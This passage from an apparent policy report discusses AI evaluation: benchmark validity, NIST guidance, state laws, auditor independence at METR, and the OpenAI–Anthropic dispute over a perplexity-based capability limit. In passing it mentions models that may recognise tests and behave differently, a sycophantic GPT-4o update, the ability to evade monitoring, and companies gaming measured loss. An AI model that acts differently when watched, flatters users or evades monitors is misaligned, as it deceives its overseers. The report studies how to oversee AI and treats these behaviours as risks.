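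An audit trail reveals only some of the problems with a benchmark score. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganizes a team because a model scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The director would learn about memorized and faulty tasks from an audit trail, but would need a comparison with real use to learn that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

### Voluntary guidance

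Government guidance could make such reports routine. In January 2026, NIST published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose of a test, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations, though NIST hopes it will also help people who buy AI systems.

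NIST took comments on its draft guidance until March 31 and doesn't appear to have published a final version. It asked, among other things, when automated benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of evaluation. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups welcomed the draft's work on validity and asked NIST to expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) highlighted research on agent reliability.

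By July, NAAIMES (2026) was referring testers to the NIST document for advice on agents. NAAIMES's own guide doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, so an organization could follow every step and still draw an unsupported conclusion from a flawless test.

NIST has also started testing models itself, using data the models haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will begin with models that handle both images and text. Because NIST has no model to sell, it has less reason than a company to keep quiet about a faulty hidden test, but outsiders can't inspect the questions.

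### What the rules require

Several laws and agreements now cover the largest developers. The table lists the duties most relevant to evaluation.

| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Rigorous evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with outside evaluators in most cases |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days |
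| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

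A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to show that a test is valid. Suppose that under a company's framework, a model counts as safe if it scores below 50% on a multiple-choice biology exam. The company publishes the framework, runs the exam, reports a score of 40% and releases the model. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 40% can't help someone make a weapon, but an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would find nothing wrong.

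Publication still has some value, because people can criticize a bad test once they know about it. SB 53 also requires large developers to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can honestly report a score that means very little.

The EU code comes closest to requiring proof of validity. Companies that sign it agree that their evaluations of systemic risks will be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity means that a result holds outside the test, which few developers have shown for any benchmark. The code lets a company go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

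The White House accord has the tightest deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are known.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that goes further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, and limits on the speed of development.

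Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge their reasoning. Her argument is strongest for loss-of-control risk, because nobody has a settled way to measure it. Auditors can already check simpler things, such as whether a benchmark's tests match its instructions.

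### Lessons from drugs, cars and aircraft

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that testing made products in older industries safer when it tracked real risks, when people kept revising what they measured, and when public institutions supported it.

Drug companies test a product in stages before approval, then report side effects that appear later. A US database of reports about vaccines helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. AI companies could copy this, and they have the advantage of seeing how people use their products every day. OpenAI, for example, noticed within days that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic.

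Slower harms are harder to detect. A developer may replace a model after ten weeks, before anyone can tell whether it makes people emotionally dependent, whereas a vaccine stays the same while doctors collect reports. The AI company also usually owns the evidence, while doctors and vaccine manufacturers have to report serious side effects to a public agency.

Aircraft designers can use simulations to find faults before risking a pilot's life because they understand the physics well and can check a simulated wing against a real one. Nobody has an equally good theory of how people talk to chatbots, and the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study were poor stand-ins for real ones. Developers can still use simulated users to look for problems, but they can't yet rely on them to show that a product is safe.

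Officials have changed what they measure in car safety over time. They first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its occupants, and later on pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar step for AI-written code. If developers learn that people often misunderstand code that works, they can add a readability test. METR's patch reviews provide some of the evidence such a test would need.

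Crash tests are easier to interpret than AI tests because a car has one main purpose, behaves in much the same way each time, and can't detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen, however, programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Evaluators need similar evidence from ordinary use when a model may recognize a test.

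The US car safety agency, which grew out of a 1966 law, could also act on what it found, and manufacturers had recalled millions of defective vehicles by the early 1980s. Weidinger and colleagues cite a government estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts and better designs saved many of those lives, so testing doesn't account for the whole figure, but the agency could make companies adopt such improvements. NIST has no comparable power under its guidance on benchmarks.

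Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing models than it may appear. Running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in access fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones. The fees were less than a hundredth of a percent of the revenue at which New York's law begins to apply. Studies of real users cost much more, and by the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had considered how people interact with it.

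### How independent the auditors are

An audit is credible only to the extent that the auditor is free to find and report unfavorable results. METR's terms with OpenAI in June 2026 and with Anthropic that autumn show how much that freedom can vary.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, AI research assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, its raw reasoning, a version that METR calls "railfree", and answers to a questionnaire | A private version of a risk report and extensive other non-public data |
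| Developer's control over the text | Review and approval, with a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information | A right to redact non-public information |
| METR's protection | Free to publish whatever depended only on public information | Free to disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them |

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential material, and METR reported that it changed no conclusions because of this check. It still warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". That warning was justified, because an informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding would block a launch.

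A developer with the right to block reports could mislead readers even if every published report were accurate. Suppose it commissions ten assessments, three of them unfavorable, and blocks two of the unfavorable ones. Readers would see one unfavorable report in eight instead of three in ten. The right to disclose redactions reduces this problem because readers at least learn that something is missing.

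METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Deeper access therefore improved METR's understanding more than the public's ability to check it.

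METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of tests it had run itself, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey of Anthropic's employees was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". These criticisms were the most useful part of the review, and a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed them.

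Their disagreement in November was more consequential. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to go further. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's published criticism shows that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, but it hasn't yet had to oppose a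 release that Anthropic badly wanted.

Payment is another possible source of pressure. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a consulting fee, but losing that free use would make METR's work harder. Anthropic now says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was working with SecureBio and Accenture. Having several evaluators helps only if the company can't choose which of their findings to publish.

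Auditors also need enough time. An auditor with only a few days, as some of OpenAI's testers had in 2025, can rerun a test but would struggle to find out whether it measures the right thing. A contract with fixed access, a minimum period for the work, and a right to publish after removing trade secrets would address most of these problems. It would be more convincing if the company couldn't end it after an unwelcome finding.

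### A dispute over one number

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to AI capability, which would make valid measurement even more important. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

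loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ, perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

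*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a proposal under which companies would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They might first need a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The limit would depend on "perplexity and other measurements".

The best case for perplexity is that it avoids many of the faults of other tests. It needs no AI judge or rubric, because the model's predictions are scored against the actual text. OpenAI measures it on private code that it keeps out of training, which guards against contamination. Companies can calculate it before the later stages of training, while they still have time to stop. Models may saturate a benchmark within a year, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity across its models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity also reflects gains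 from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts part of this case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures. His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of a model's ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists examples from his post, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

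| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but a lower index than o1 and o3. OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed OpenAI for most of that time.

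Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Companies could also alter the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit would reverse the usual incentive, because a company near it would want its model to look worse at predicting text. The company could, for example, train the model less on the kind of code in the test and teach it the same skills later.

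Losses from different companies' models are also hard to compare because each company uses its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the second divides it into 30% more tokens. If the first model's loss is 0.90 per token, the second's is 0.90 / 1.3, or 0.69, which falls inside Pachocki's window even though the second model is no better. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit for this reason. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens.

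Even on the same text, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each step. Model A always gives the correct token a probability of 51%, so it always ranks it first, and its loss is 0.67. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 90% in four cases out of five and 10% in the fifth. It's right only 80% of the time, but its loss is 0.54. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. The proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs among real models, and the long trend in OpenAI's data suggests that loss usually falls as models improve.

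Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much a limit would miss. Among open models that reason before answering, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as at the open frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which anyone who wants to slow AI would consider a large effect. But companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, which might raise the 52%.

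Kaplan prefers several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they're harder to measure. Anthropic's capability index is also an internal score that outsiders would have to trust. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor some of its figures.

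The two positions overlap, since Pachocki allows for other measurements and Kaplan would keep loss as one of them. Kaplan has the better argument about what a limit should cover, because a model's dangers depend on its abilities once all its training is done. Pachocki's measure could still give an early warning that a much stronger model is coming.

Neither company should be the sole evaluator of its own models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI names no outside verifier in its essays, whereas Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator could keep one secret collection of text, measure the loss per character of every company's models on it, and then test the finished models for dangerous abilities. The companies would first have to agree on what happens when the results conflict.
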